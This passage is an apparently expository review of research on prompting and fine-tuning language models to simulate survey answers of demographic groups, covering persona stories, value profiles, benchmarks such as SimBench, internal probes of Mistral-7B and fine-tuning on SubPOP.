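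The paper's headline improvements are larger, at up to 18 percent in matching the answers and 27 percent in consistency. But it gives the same two figures for the gap between well-matched stories and randomly assigned ones, which is not a comparison with labels. With randomly assigned stories, Llama's distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than with either list of traits, which suggests that using a poorly matched story is worse than using no story.

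*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into a web platform with 34,907 stories. These are longer than the originals and follow the interview format of *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), in which a base model answers a series of questions about one life and another model reviews the result. For each story and attribute, the platform stores the inferred probability that the narrator belongs to each category, rather than a fixed identity. A user who asks for women aged 18 to 24 gets the stories with the highest product of two probabilities, that the narrator is a woman and that the narrator is aged 18 to 24.

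Users can also add their own attribute by writing a multiple-choice question. The platform asks a language model the question one or more times for each story and stores the resulting probabilities. This lets users look for shift workers who care for a parent, but they first have to turn that description into categories.

Yu and colleagues repeated the test on the three Pew surveys with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The stories had distances of 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139, compared with 0.235, 0.346 and 0.180 for the better list of traits on each survey. These reductions of 23 to 37 percent are far larger than in the original study, which might be due to longer stories, the different model, or the larger pool, which allows closer matches. The researchers again matched stories to respondents by recorded demographics, so the test does not cover attributes that users add. A story that a model labels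 "shift worker" may not lead to the answers a shift worker would give, and the researchers warn that the inferred labels can contain errors and stereotypes.

It is unclear whether more detailed descriptions are better. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that simulated personality scores come closer to human norms as profiles become more detailed and realistic. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that simulated opinions become more skewed as a model writes more of the persona. These results may both hold, since one concerns personality scores and the other opinions. A model that fills in the details can also add associations nobody requested. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), several models asked to write personas with extreme psychoticism, a personality trait, produced a marked excess of LGBTQ+ and non-binary people.

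### What people value

Two people of the same age, sex and religion can want very different things. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, describe each person by a short text on what they value, such as "Strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy." A language model writes this value profile from some of the person's earlier answers. A second model, fine-tuned on other people's answers, uses the profile to predict how the person will respond to something new. When asked about choosing not to get a vaccine, the second model gave "moral" a probability of 92 percent for the liberty profile and "immoral" a probability of 94 percent for a profile that put the collective good first.

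To measure how much a description reveals about people, the researchers train one predictor with the description and one without it, then compare the two on people left out of training. The usable information is I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R), where X is the question, Y the answer and R the description. Each H is a predictor's average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer. On all four larger datasets, the best descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the usable information in the answers from which the model wrote them.

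Demographics usually contained much less predictive information than value profiles. The exception was OpinionQA, where political affiliation is a strong predictor and demographics did better than value profiles. The comparison also gives value profiles an advantage, because they are based on the person's own answers to similar questions. This method can't produce a profile for someone who hasn't answered any questions.

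Value profiles can also define groups. Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted people's answers when each person was assigned to the profile that suited them. On OpinionQA, two profiles kept 51 percent of the usable information, and four predicted answers better than self-reported ideology did. One of the resulting groups was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal, so these groups largely matched a familiar category. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, the groups differed in how much offensive language they would tolerate and cut across all the demographic categories, so no demographic list would have contained them. However, a researcher needs some of a new person's ratings to place them in one of these groups.

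A profile is also a guess about why a person gave their ratings. Someone who rates a joke as harmless may value free speech, or may have missed the slur. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different values can explain the same ratings and that the model's selection among them may be arbitrary.

Surveys that ask about values directly leave less to guess. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) builds synthetic populations from the World Values Survey. The researchers draw real respondents from a country and take each one's answers to the questions behind two well-known scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. A program turns each answer into a sentence, and each respondent's sentences form one persona. The model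 answers other survey questions as each persona, and the researchers average the results.

For most pairings of the twelve models and ten countries tested, the value sentences predicted the average national answer better than the country's name or a sociodemographic description did. The gains were largest for countries that training data represents poorly, such as Ghana. Adding the respondent's nationality to the value sentences made only a modest difference.

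The simulated answers were much too alike, a problem that can occur even when their average is right. Abels and colleagues corrected this with q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(βr_k), where p_k is the model's probability for option k and r_k is the option's position on the scale. The first factor flattens the distribution through temperature scaling, and β tilts it to keep the average unchanged. This brought the spread much closer to the human one, but the correction requires human data, because they chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions.

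The two studies had opposite results on whether summarising answers helps. In the Sorensen study, raw answers predicted better than profiles, while Abels and colleagues found that value sentences worked better than raw answers. Only the Sorensen team fine-tuned the predictor, and a model may need that training to use raw answers well.

### Records of behaviour

Lee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet anonymised film reviews, shopping histories and answers to earlier surveys, one person at a time. The model wrote a persona for each person and guessed their value on each of the eleven attributes, with a confidence score. To simulate men, the researchers took the 30 personas that the model had most confidently labelled male, asked for a percentage distribution from each, and averaged the results. The baseline used a single label, as in "You are Male."

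The table gives the average total variation from the human answers. The last two columns average over personas from the General Social Survey (GSS, a long-running US survey) and two OpinionQA surveys, excluding whichever survey is the target. In the last column, the researchers assigned personas to groups by the source respondents' true demographics instead of the model's guesses.

| Target survey | Single label | Shopping | Film reviews | Other surveys, guessed groups | Other surveys, true groups |
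|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSS | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.157 |
| OpinionQA, guns | 0.178 | 0.189 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.186 |
| OpinionQA, gender | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| SocSci210, gender | 0.323 | 0.309 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.317 |
| SocSci210, inequality | 0.204 | 0.208 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.191 |

Across all the behavioural and survey data sources, personas from outside the target survey beat the single label in only 4 of 30 comparisons. Lee and colleagues attribute this largely to a mismatch between the people behind the personas and the people in the target group. Some of the mismatch comes from wrong guesses about demographics. On the GSS, the model's high-confidence guesses were right 81 percent of the time, and its less confident ones 39 percent.

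Assigning personas by true demographics lowered the error in all 12 comparisons where the researchers could do it, from an average of 0.224 to 0.208. This shows that assignment matters, and Lee and colleagues call the improvement substantial, but it only brought the personas' average error down to that of the single label over the same comparisons.

Personas did better when they came from the target survey itself. Lee and colleagues built them from answers to 80 percent of the GSS questions and predicted answers to the rest. These personas beat the single label only when the model was also given each person's true demographics. The error then averaged 0.134, against 0.149 for the single label, and was lower in all three random splits of the questions. Without the true demographics, the error was 0.163.

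This test suits labels because every group in it consists of Americans who share one recorded attribute. For example, "male" fully defines the group "men". Personas might help more with groups that are harder to name, but the study doesn't include any.

### Traits from published research

Anyone who writes a persona has to decide which traits matter for the question. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) base that choice on social science. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of people and had it extract which traits each study linked to which outcomes.

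For a new task, such as predicting who believes false headlines, the program selects the 20 most relevant studies and joins their findings into a network. It scores each psychological trait by how many findings link it to demographics and how many link it to the outcome, and in the experiments it keeps the top three traits. For false headlines, one of the three is cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition. The program then takes demographics from real survey or census records and draws each simulated person's traits from distributions that depend on those demographics.

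The studies supply only part of this information, because their abstracts rarely report how a trait is distributed and most give the direction of an effect without its size. GPT-5.2 estimates the missing information, and human evaluators checked its estimates against a sample of full papers.

Ye and colleagues compared the result with real respondents on three tasks, using three models. On false headlines, MetaPersona had the lowest error with every model. With GPT-5.2, the error, measured as Wasserstein distance, fell from 0.248 with demographics alone to 0.118. On software developers' feelings about AI tools, GPT-5.2's agreement with real answers rose to 0.320, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while no other method exceeded 0.073. But on income redistribution, GPT-5.2 did worse with the added traits than with demographics alone (a distance of 0.642 against 0.583). The researchers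 conclude that the method helps most when an outcome depends on traits that demographics don't capture.

MetaPersona adapts its list of categories to the question, which is an improvement over a fixed list. But it still relies on a list, and it needs a population that can be sampled by observable demographics.

### Describing shift workers who care for a parent

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether shift workers who care for a parent think employers should publish work schedules two weeks ahead.

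The version with labels is "You work shifts. You care for a parent." A survey that recorded both facts and asked about schedules could test the model's answers for this group. If the model predicted 80 percent support and a large sample of the group gave 55 percent, the description would have failed. A survey that recorded only shift work could test the prediction for shift workers in general, but not for those who also care for a parent.

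A story might begin, "I'm on nights at the parcel depot, four on and three off. Mum fell in March, so I make her breakfast before I go to bed." No survey could prove this story wrong, since a real person could have written it, but a collection of stories can misrepresent the group, for example if most narrators work nights while most of the real group rotates between days and evenings. On Anamnesis, the researcher could add "works shifts" and "cares for a parent" as attributes. A story's score would be the product of its probabilities for the two attributes, so a story with 0.9 and 0.2 would score 0.18, and one with 0.6 and 0.7 would score 0.42. This ranking favours stories in which both attributes are obvious, which may be about people whose lives revolve around shift work and caring. Human readers could check that the labels fit the stories, but not that real carers who work shifts share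 the narrators' opinions.

Shift workers who care for a parent might be described by their values: "Puts family before career. Would take a predictable week over higher pay." Using this description to predict that they want schedules published early relies on two claims. The first is that people with these values want early schedules, which a researcher can test on anyone who has answered questions about values. The second is that shift workers who care for a parent hold these values, which can only be tested with members of that group. Success on the first, easier test could be misleading, because the description mentions neither shift work nor caring for a parent and would also fit many teachers.

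Stories and values can convey things that a list of labels leaves out. The evidence that they improve accuracy comes from people who had already answered a survey, and much of it relies on recorded demographics to match personas to those people. For a group that surveys don't record, researchers have to find members and ask them.

That can be expensive. If 15 percent of adults work shifts, 5 percent care for a parent and the two are unrelated, then 0.75 percent of adults belong to the group. A survey of 5,000 adults would include about 38 of them, giving a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for an answer that half of them choose. This is enough to detect a grossly exaggerated description of the group, but not to choose between two reasonable ones. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 members, which would mean screening more than 50,000 adults.

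## Do the generated answers match those of real group members?

A prompted model has the best chance of matching the answers of real group members for groups such as Democrats, Catholics and people over 65, because its training text contains plenty by and about them. These groups have also answered thousands of survey questions, so researchers can compare the model's answers with real ones. Surveys can rarely identify a group as specific as shift workers who care for a parent.

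Comparing the generated answers with those of real group members can address three questions. Are the generated answers close to the group's? Are they closer than the answers the model gives when the prompt describes no one? When the prompt names a different group, do the answers change in the way the two groups really differ? A model may do well on one of these questions and badly on the others.

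Suppose support for a policy is 70, 65, 60 and 45 percent in four equally large age groups. Model A estimates 60 percent whichever group the prompt describes. Model B gets every difference between the groups right, but all its figures are 12 points too high.

| Age group | Real support | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 70 | 60 | 82 |
| 30 to 49 | 65 | 60 | 77 |
| 50 to 64 | 60 | 60 | 72 |
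| 65 and over | 45 | 60 | 57 |
| Average error | | 7.5 | 12 |

Model A, a group-blind baseline, gives answers much closer to the real ones than Model B does. Guessing 50 percent for everybody would be off by 12.5 points on average. Model A reduces that error by 40 percent, and Model B by only 4 percent. However, Model B exactly reproduces the real 25-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups, while Model A shows no difference between them.

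Comparing answers with and without a description doesn't reveal Model B's strength either. If it answers 72 percent without a description, its average error across the four groups is again 12 points, so the descriptions seem to add nothing. A researcher has to compare Model B's answers across groups to see what it gets right.

### How close are the answers?

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scores models in the same way as the example, using the formula S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)), where TV is total variation, P is the human answer distribution, Q is the model's and U is a uniform guess. It averages the denominator over each dataset because the ratio would otherwise be undefined when the human answers are uniform. A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

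The benchmark combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. Some are opinion surveys, and others contain moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests or jokes to rate. The researchers tested 45 commercial and open models, all from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Most of the others scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

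More capable models may improve on these scores. Larger models generally did better within each family, and across eight models, scores correlated strongly (0.94) with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But longer reasoning before answering did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.46 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens.

The best models did well on ordinary survey questions and less well on choices, such as whether to accept a gamble. On tests of Machiavellianism and belief in conspiracies, even they often did worse than a uniform guess, possibly because their training discourages answers that express such views.

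Scores also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The advantage shrank as human answers became more varied, and the base models scored higher on the most divisive questions. Some of this may come from how the researchers measured the models' answers, because they used letter probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones.

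For named groups, the benchmark has 6,343 test cases from five large surveys, all on questions where groups differ a lot. The researchers compared how well a model predicted a group's answers with how well it predicted the whole population's answers to the same question. All five model settings in this comparison predicted the groups' answers less accurately, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The gap was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for men and women (1.2 points).

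The drop in scores shows that groups are harder to predict than the whole population. A model that ignored the description and repeated its answer for the whole population would usually score lower too, because the groups differ from the population. Since the two scores are measured against different targets, the drop doesn't show whether the descriptions made the answers worse, or whether the models used them at all.

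### Does the description help?

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, to predict how individual US respondents to the World Values Survey answered 31 questions. They compared two prompts against the same real answers. One described the person by up to eight attributes, including age, education, income and religion, and the other was identical but left out the description.

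The next table shows the share of exact matches and a second score that gives partial credit for answers near the right option on a scale.

| Prompt | Exact match | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.273 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, no description | 0.370 | 0.621 |
| Llama-2-13B, described person | 0.366 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, no description | 0.391 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, described person | 0.398 | 0.627 |

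Both models clearly beat a random guess, but the description made no significant difference to either. The paper's abstract says that descriptions often significantly reduce performance, especially for small groups, but its detailed results give little support for this. Only six of the 184 comparisons between the two prompts within subgroups pass even the loosest threshold for significance (p < 0.1), fewer than the 18 or so expected by chance.

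Exact matching is also a poor test of an answer distribution. If 60 percent of a group says yes and 40 percent says no, a model that always answers yes is right 60 percent of the time. A model that answers yes for a random 60 percent of people is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though its distribution matches the group's. So a model scores higher by giving everyone the most common answer, which it can do without a description.

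Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable result by scoring distributions of answers. They tested six open Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four surveys from the United States and Germany. From each survey they picked 20 questions, half with very uniform human answers and half with very divided ones. The model answered once for each real respondent, using a prompt that described the respondent by five attributes. The researchers then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the pooled answers and the real ones. As a baseline, they ran a prompt without any description the same number of times.

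Models given descriptions did better than the baseline no matter how the researchers chose the attributes, and the advantage was greatest on divisive questions. Without a description, the models did better on questions where people agreed, which makes sense if the models return much the same answer on every run.

This is good evidence that descriptions can improve an estimate for a whole population. It is weaker evidence about groups, because pooled answers can match the population's even if the wrong groups give them, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups with swapped percentages. The personas may have helped just by making the answers more varied. Fröhling and colleagues did not test personas with randomly chosen attributes, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from varying the prompt.

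The choice of attributes did matter. Each language model did better with the five attributes that correlated most strongly with people's real answers than with the five it selected as most useful for the question. The attributes could include attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so a persona might contain a person's views on related subjects. The eight attributes in the Taday Morocho study were all sociodemographic, which may be another reason for the different results. Earlier research that Fröhling and colleagues review found that such attributes usually explain less than 10 percent of the variation in how people label texts. But choosing attributes by correlation requires real answers to the question being predicted, so it can't be done for a question nobody has asked. A survey with a similar question might serve instead.

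### Does the model use the identity in the prompt?

A description may fail to help because the model has no accurate information about the group, or because that information doesn't affect the answer. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked inside Mistral-7B, a small open base model from 2023, to distinguish these possibilities. The human answers came from 15 Pew surveys. Robbani formed 169 groups of at least 30 respondents each from six pairs of attributes, such as age with party and race with religion.

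A model like this processes text in layers (Mistral-7B has 32). Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information from earlier words to later ones. The numbers they compute are called activations, and Robbani asks three questions about them.

A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a group's answers from the language model's activations. Robbani trained probes on most of the groups and tested them on a group left out of training. For groups defined by age and party, the best probe's predictions were closer to the real answers (a Wasserstein distance of 0.211) than the language model's own answers were (0.300). This suggests that the activations contain useful information missing from the language model's answers.

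However, that information isn't necessarily about the group. Robbani also tried a group-blind baseline, which predicts a group's answers to a question by averaging the other groups' real answers to it, and its distance was 0.133. This baseline has an unfair advantage over the prompted model because it uses real survey answers, but it shows that knowing how Americans in general answer a question is enough to predict most groups' answers closely. The probe's training data also included other groups' answers to the same questions, so the probe could have beaten the model by learning about the questions alone.

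If the model represents a group's identity faithfully, groups that give similar survey answers should have similar activations. Robbani measured how far apart each pair of groups was in their survey answers, averaged over up to 300 questions, and in the model's activations. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

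Robbani calculated this correlation at 1,089 places in the model, including all 1,024 attention heads. The best of so many candidates will look good partly by luck, so Robbani chose heads on one part of the data and scored them on another. The correlations were about 0.6 for age with party and for education with income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race with religion. Some similarity could come from the wording of the descriptions, since "30–49" resembles "50–64" as text. After allowing for this, one head in layer 11 still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six attribute pairs, all but race with religion.

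These figures come from prompts that contained only a description. When Robbani added a survey question, the correlation at that head fell from 0.67 to 0.39 for age with party and from 0.67 to 0.10 for education with income. The arrangement of groups was therefore much less accurate at the point where the model had to answer.

Robbani's simplest test of whether the identity affects the answers is to replace the whole description of group A in the prompt with that of group B. The test measures how much closer this brings the model to B's real answers: d(P_B, Q_A) − d(P_B, Q_B), where P stands for a group's real answers, Q for the model's answers and d for Wasserstein distance. The average improvement was about 0.004, less than 2 percent of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 percentage points, while the model's answers for them differed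 by 1.7.

This kind of average can hide real differences. Suppose 70 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B support a policy, and the model gives 30 and 20 percent. The model gets the 10-point gap between the groups exactly right. But switching the description from A to B moves its answer 10 points further from B's real figure, while switching from B to A moves it 10 points closer to A's, so the average improvement is zero. Such cancelling is most likely when a model's errors are large compared with how far its answers move, as Mistral-7B's were.

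Another of Robbani's tests avoids this problem. It ranks the groups on each question by the model's predictions and compares that ranking with the real one, so an error that is the same for every group doesn't affect the result. The average rank correlation was only 0.06 to 0.11, depending on the attribute pair, whereas two fresh samples of real people would reach 0.81 to 0.86. The probes did no better than the model's own answers, at 0.02 to 0.07 for the whole of layer 11. Mistral-7B seems to contain rough information about which groups are alike across hundreds of questions, but little that the probes could read about how they differ on any one question.

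Robbani also tried to steer the answers with activation patching, which changes the model's activations directly. The experiment runs the model with group B's description, copies the activations from all 32 heads of one layer at the words that state the identity, and puts them into a run with group A's description. If the model uses the copied information, its answer should move towards group B's real answers. For each attribute pair, Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups on the 20 questions where they disagreed most.

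The clearest effect was for race with political ideology, where patching layer 11 moved the answers in the right direction and produced 42 percent of the effect of replacing the whole description (p = 0.002). Of the 12 tests at layers chosen in advance, only this one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the model's arrangement of these groups was one of the less accurate ones. Its arrangement for age with party was one of the most accurate, but the patching result there was only suggestive and did not remain significant after correction. An accurate internal representation therefore does not necessarily shape the answer. Six attribute pairs are too few to establish a general relationship, and patching one layer could miss information that the model stores in several.

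Robbani ran the patching experiments only on Mistral-7B, but repeated the replacement test on its instruction-tuned version. For the tuned model, the change was 3.9 percent of the error, compared with 3.2 percent for the base model measured the same way. The tuned model's answers for a group were closer to that group's real answers than to another group's in 64 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Its answers were also much less accurate overall than the base model's, with an average error of 0.66 instead of 0.37.

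All of these answers were read from letter probabilities, and GPT-4 did worse than a uniform guess when its answers were read that way. Mistral-7B's answers barely changed with the description, but this isn't true of other models. GPT-4o-mini's answers, for example, moved much too far for high earners on the bills question. A model can therefore score low on closeness either by ignoring the group or by exaggerating it.

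### Are the differences between groups right?

Larger models can also get the pattern of disagreement wrong. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in reality are also far apart when a model simulates them. It used political opinions from OpinionQA, moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine project, and ratings of how appealing websites look. Good simulation would produce strong positive correlations between real and simulated disagreement, but the correlations were weak or negative on all three tasks. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of −0.37 on websites, and Llama-3.2-90B had one of about −0.30 on moral dilemmas.

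If the groups hardly differ in reality, sampling noise would determine which pairs seem to disagree most, and a weak correlation would be unsurprising. That could well apply to taste in websites. But noise in the human data would pull correlations towards zero, so it wouldn't by itself explain clearly negative ones.

Simulated groups should also reproduce the links between answers to different questions, which tests of single questions don't measure. For example, if groups that attach more importance to family also tend to have more respect for authority, simulated groups should show the same link. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* with Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They simulated ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans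 and people from the Middle East.

On single questions, persona prompting brought the answers closer to the real ones for every group except liberals. Even without a description, the generated answers varied less than people's, and persona prompting reduced that variation further.

To study the links between questions, the researchers calculated each group's average answer to every question with ordered options. For each pair of questions, they then measured how strongly the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. This gave one table of correlations for the real groups and another for the simulated ones. The correlation between the two tables was only 0.158. Randomly shuffling the human averages gave about 0, and comparing two random halves of the human respondents gave 0.999.

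Williams and colleagues also tested OpinionGPT, a version of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. For eight of the ten groups, its answers to single questions matched the human answers more closely than those from persona prompting did. However, its table of correlations was even less similar to the human one, at 0.090.

The test uses group averages, so it doesn't measure whether one simulated person's answers fit together. The model answered every question separately, and no simulated person completed the whole survey. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to use simulated groups for more than estimating one percentage at a time. A researcher could get plausible figures for each group's religiosity and trust in government, and still draw the wrong conclusion about whether more religious groups trust the government more.

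## Does training on some groups carry over to groups the model has not seen?

Prompted models often make poor use of group descriptions. For example, Mistral-7B's answers hardly changed with the group. Fine-tuning on survey answers could teach a model to use descriptions better, because each training example pairs a description with the real answers of the people it describes. But surveys cover few groups, so this training would be most valuable if it also improved answers for groups it left out.

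Several studies find that training on some groups improves a model's answers for groups it has not seen. It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on the group named in the prompt, because a model could match an unseen group's answers more closely just by learning how people in general answer survey questions.

### What "unseen" can mean

A group counts as unseen if the fine-tuning data included none of that group's answers. The model's original training text may still have included plenty about the group.

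Suppose a model trains on answers from four US groups: Democrats, Republicans, people who did not finish high school, and college graduates. An unseen group could differ from these in several ways.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| A value of a known attribute | People with an associate's degree |
| A whole attribute | People over 65 |
| A combination of known values | Republicans with a college degree |
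| A country | Nigerians |
| A free-text description | Shift workers who care for a parent |

A model that succeeds with one of these groups may fail with another. An associate's degree lies between the two education levels in the training data, so a model may do well by answering somewhere between them. The same training data doesn't provide this kind of help for people over 65. For shift workers who care for a parent, there may be no survey to check the model's answers against.

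Studies also differ in what information the model receives at test time. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) uses "generation" for predicting answers to new questions, or answers from new kinds of respondents, without any data from them. It uses "enhancement" for the easier case in which the model first trains on a small sample of answers to the target question.

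### Training on 22 American groups

Much of the evidence on unseen American groups comes from SubPOP, a dataset that Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built from 3,362 multiple-choice questions for *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025). They trained on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, leaving out the surveys that make up OpinionQA. They used the other 133 questions, from the General Social Survey, only for testing.

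The training data pairs each of 22 groups with the distribution of its answers to each question, for a total of about 70,000 pairs. The groups are men and women, two regions, two education levels, the top and bottom income brackets, four racial or ethnic groups, Democrats and Republicans, three political ideologies, and five religious groups (counting atheists).

Each prompt uses the question-and-answer form and names one attribute. The researchers read the model's answer distribution from the probabilities of the option letters and trained a small set of extra weights to bring it closer to the group's real distribution. Their measure of error during training was the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

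Σₐ p_H(a | q, g) × log [p_H(a | q, g) / p_M(a | q, g)]

Here a is an answer option, q the question, g the group, p_H the real share and p_M the model's probability. Training minimises the average of this sum over all question-group pairs.

Suh and colleagues chose forward KL because it heavily penalises a model for assigning low probability to an answer that many people choose. Suppose a group splits evenly between two options and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The forward KL is 1.61 with natural logarithms, and it grows without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero. Reverse KL, which swaps the roles of p_H and p_M, is only 0.64 here and cannot exceed 0.69 for an evenly split group. Training with reverse KL would therefore penalise the model less for neglecting one of the two answers.

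The researchers train the model with forward KL, although they score the results with Wasserstein distance. In a trial, training directly on Wasserstein distance gave similar scores, but unlike forward KL, it requires answer options with a natural order.

Training on the whole distribution of answers mattered more than this choice. Llama-2-7B's Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.163 when the researchers trained it only on each group's most common answer, and 0.106 when they trained it on the share of the group that gave each answer. Data that labels only the most common answer as correct is therefore poor for teaching a model how opinions are distributed within a group.

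The next table gives the average distances for the 22 training groups on OpinionQA's 500 contentious questions, which are new to the fine-tuned models. A uniform guess gives a distance of 0.178. Resampling the real respondents gives 0.031, which serves as the noise floor.

| Model | Best prompt without examples | Fine-tuned on SubPOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
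| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

The paper reports a 32 to 46 percent reduction against the best baselines, but the distances in its table give 32 to 40 percent. The reported reduction on the General Social Survey questions was 39 to 42 percent, so the improvement isn't limited to Pew's style of question.

### How much of the gap does training close?

To compare groups of different sizes, Suh and colleagues calculate how much of the closable gap the training removed. The closable gap is the distance of the untrained model minus the noise floor. For people aged 18 to 29, the untrained Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.185, the fine-tuned model 0.096, and the floor was 0.023:

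(0.185 − 0.096) / (0.185 − 0.023) = 0.089 / 0.162 = 54.9 percent

SubPOP's training data contains no age groups, so this result is for a new attribute. Most of the other unseen groups in the next table are new values of attributes in the training data, such as education.

| Unseen group | What is new | Noise floor | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | Attribute | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
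| Aged 65 and over | Attribute | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |
| High school graduates | Value | 0.017 | 0.144 | 0.092 | 41% |
| Postgraduates | Value | 0.015 | 0.174 | 0.106 | 43% |
| Very liberal | Value | 0.025 | 0.202 | 0.111 | 51% |
| Orthodox Christians | Value | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 30% |
| Race "Other" | Value | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 28% |

Training closed an average of 46.7 percent of the gap for the 22 groups in the training data and 43.1 percent for the 23 unseen groups. Among the unseen groups, the average was 44.7 percent for the four age groups and about 42.8 percent for the other 19.

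These percentages apply only to Llama-2-7B, which started out barely better than a uniform guess (0.173 against 0.178), so it had a lot of room to improve for reasons unrelated to groups.

### Is it learning about groups or about surveys?

Training on other groups can reduce a model's error on an unseen group without teaching it anything about that group. Suppose 52 percent of people under 30 support a policy, and an untrained model predicts 85 percent for every group. The model then learns from other groups that questions like this usually divide Americans about evenly, and it now predicts 55 percent for every group. Its error for people under 30 falls from 33 points to 3.

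Some of SubPOP's results fit this pattern. Training closed nearly the same share of the gap for seen groups, new values and a new attribute. If most of the improvement came from knowledge of particular groups, we might expect a larger advantage for the groups in the training data. Llama-2-7B-chat, the post-trained version of the model, had a distance of 0.308 before fine-tuning, far worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on one option letter. After fine-tuning it scored 0.109, almost the same as the base version. Much of that improvement must have come from spreading probability more sensibly across the options.

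The remaining errors also fit this explanation. After training, the model was closest to groups near the middle of American society, such as high school graduates (0.092), people aged 30 to 49 (0.093) and political independents (0.093). It was further from people aged 65 and over, even though their noise floor is among the lowest. A model that gave everyone the same average answer would produce a similar pattern, as would a model that used the descriptions correctly but too weakly.

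Suh and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested whether the fine-tuned model responds to the group in the prompt. They compared people at six education levels and measured how much each pair of groups differed in their real survey answers. The further apart two groups were in education, the more their answers differed. They then measured how far each group's real answers were from the model's answers for every level. If the model uses the description, real postgraduates' answers should be closer to its answers for college graduates than to its answers for people without a high school diploma.

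The fine-tuned model had trained on only two of the six education levels, "less than high school" and "college graduate/some postgrad", but it reproduced a pattern like the human one. The untrained model did not. This is evidence that training taught the model to use the description.

However, three of the four unseen education levels lie between the two the model was trained on. The model can correctly predict the views of people with an associate's degree by answering somewhere between the least educated group and the college graduates. Only postgraduates lie outside the trained range. The age groups provide a stronger test, because the model had not been trained on any age group, and the researchers report a similar resemblance there. The exception was the race category "Other", which the model predicted badly. Suh and colleagues suggest that people in this category are too varied for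 the model to infer their views from those of the other groups.

The test also doesn't measure how much of the improvement depends on the description. Suppose support for a policy is 40, 50 and 60 percent at three education levels, from lowest to highest, and the model predicts 49, 50 and 51. Measured against the least educated group's actual 40 percent, these predictions are off by 9, 10 and 11 points, so the order is exactly right. But a group-blind baseline that predicts 50 percent for everyone would be off by 10 points for that group, so the description has reduced the error by only one point.

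To separate the two effects, a researcher could train a second copy of the model on the same questions, using "an American" as the only description in every prompt and the national answer distribution as the target for each question. Comparing the two copies on unseen groups would show what the descriptions add. Suh and colleagues did not include this comparison, although they ask in their conclusion why the model generalises and when it might fail.

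Wang and colleagues later compared their weighted panels of personas, whose members don't represent demographic groups, with a model fine-tuned on survey answers. The panels performed competitively while using less than 3 percent of the training data, so a good match with a survey's totals doesn't have to come from knowledge of named groups.

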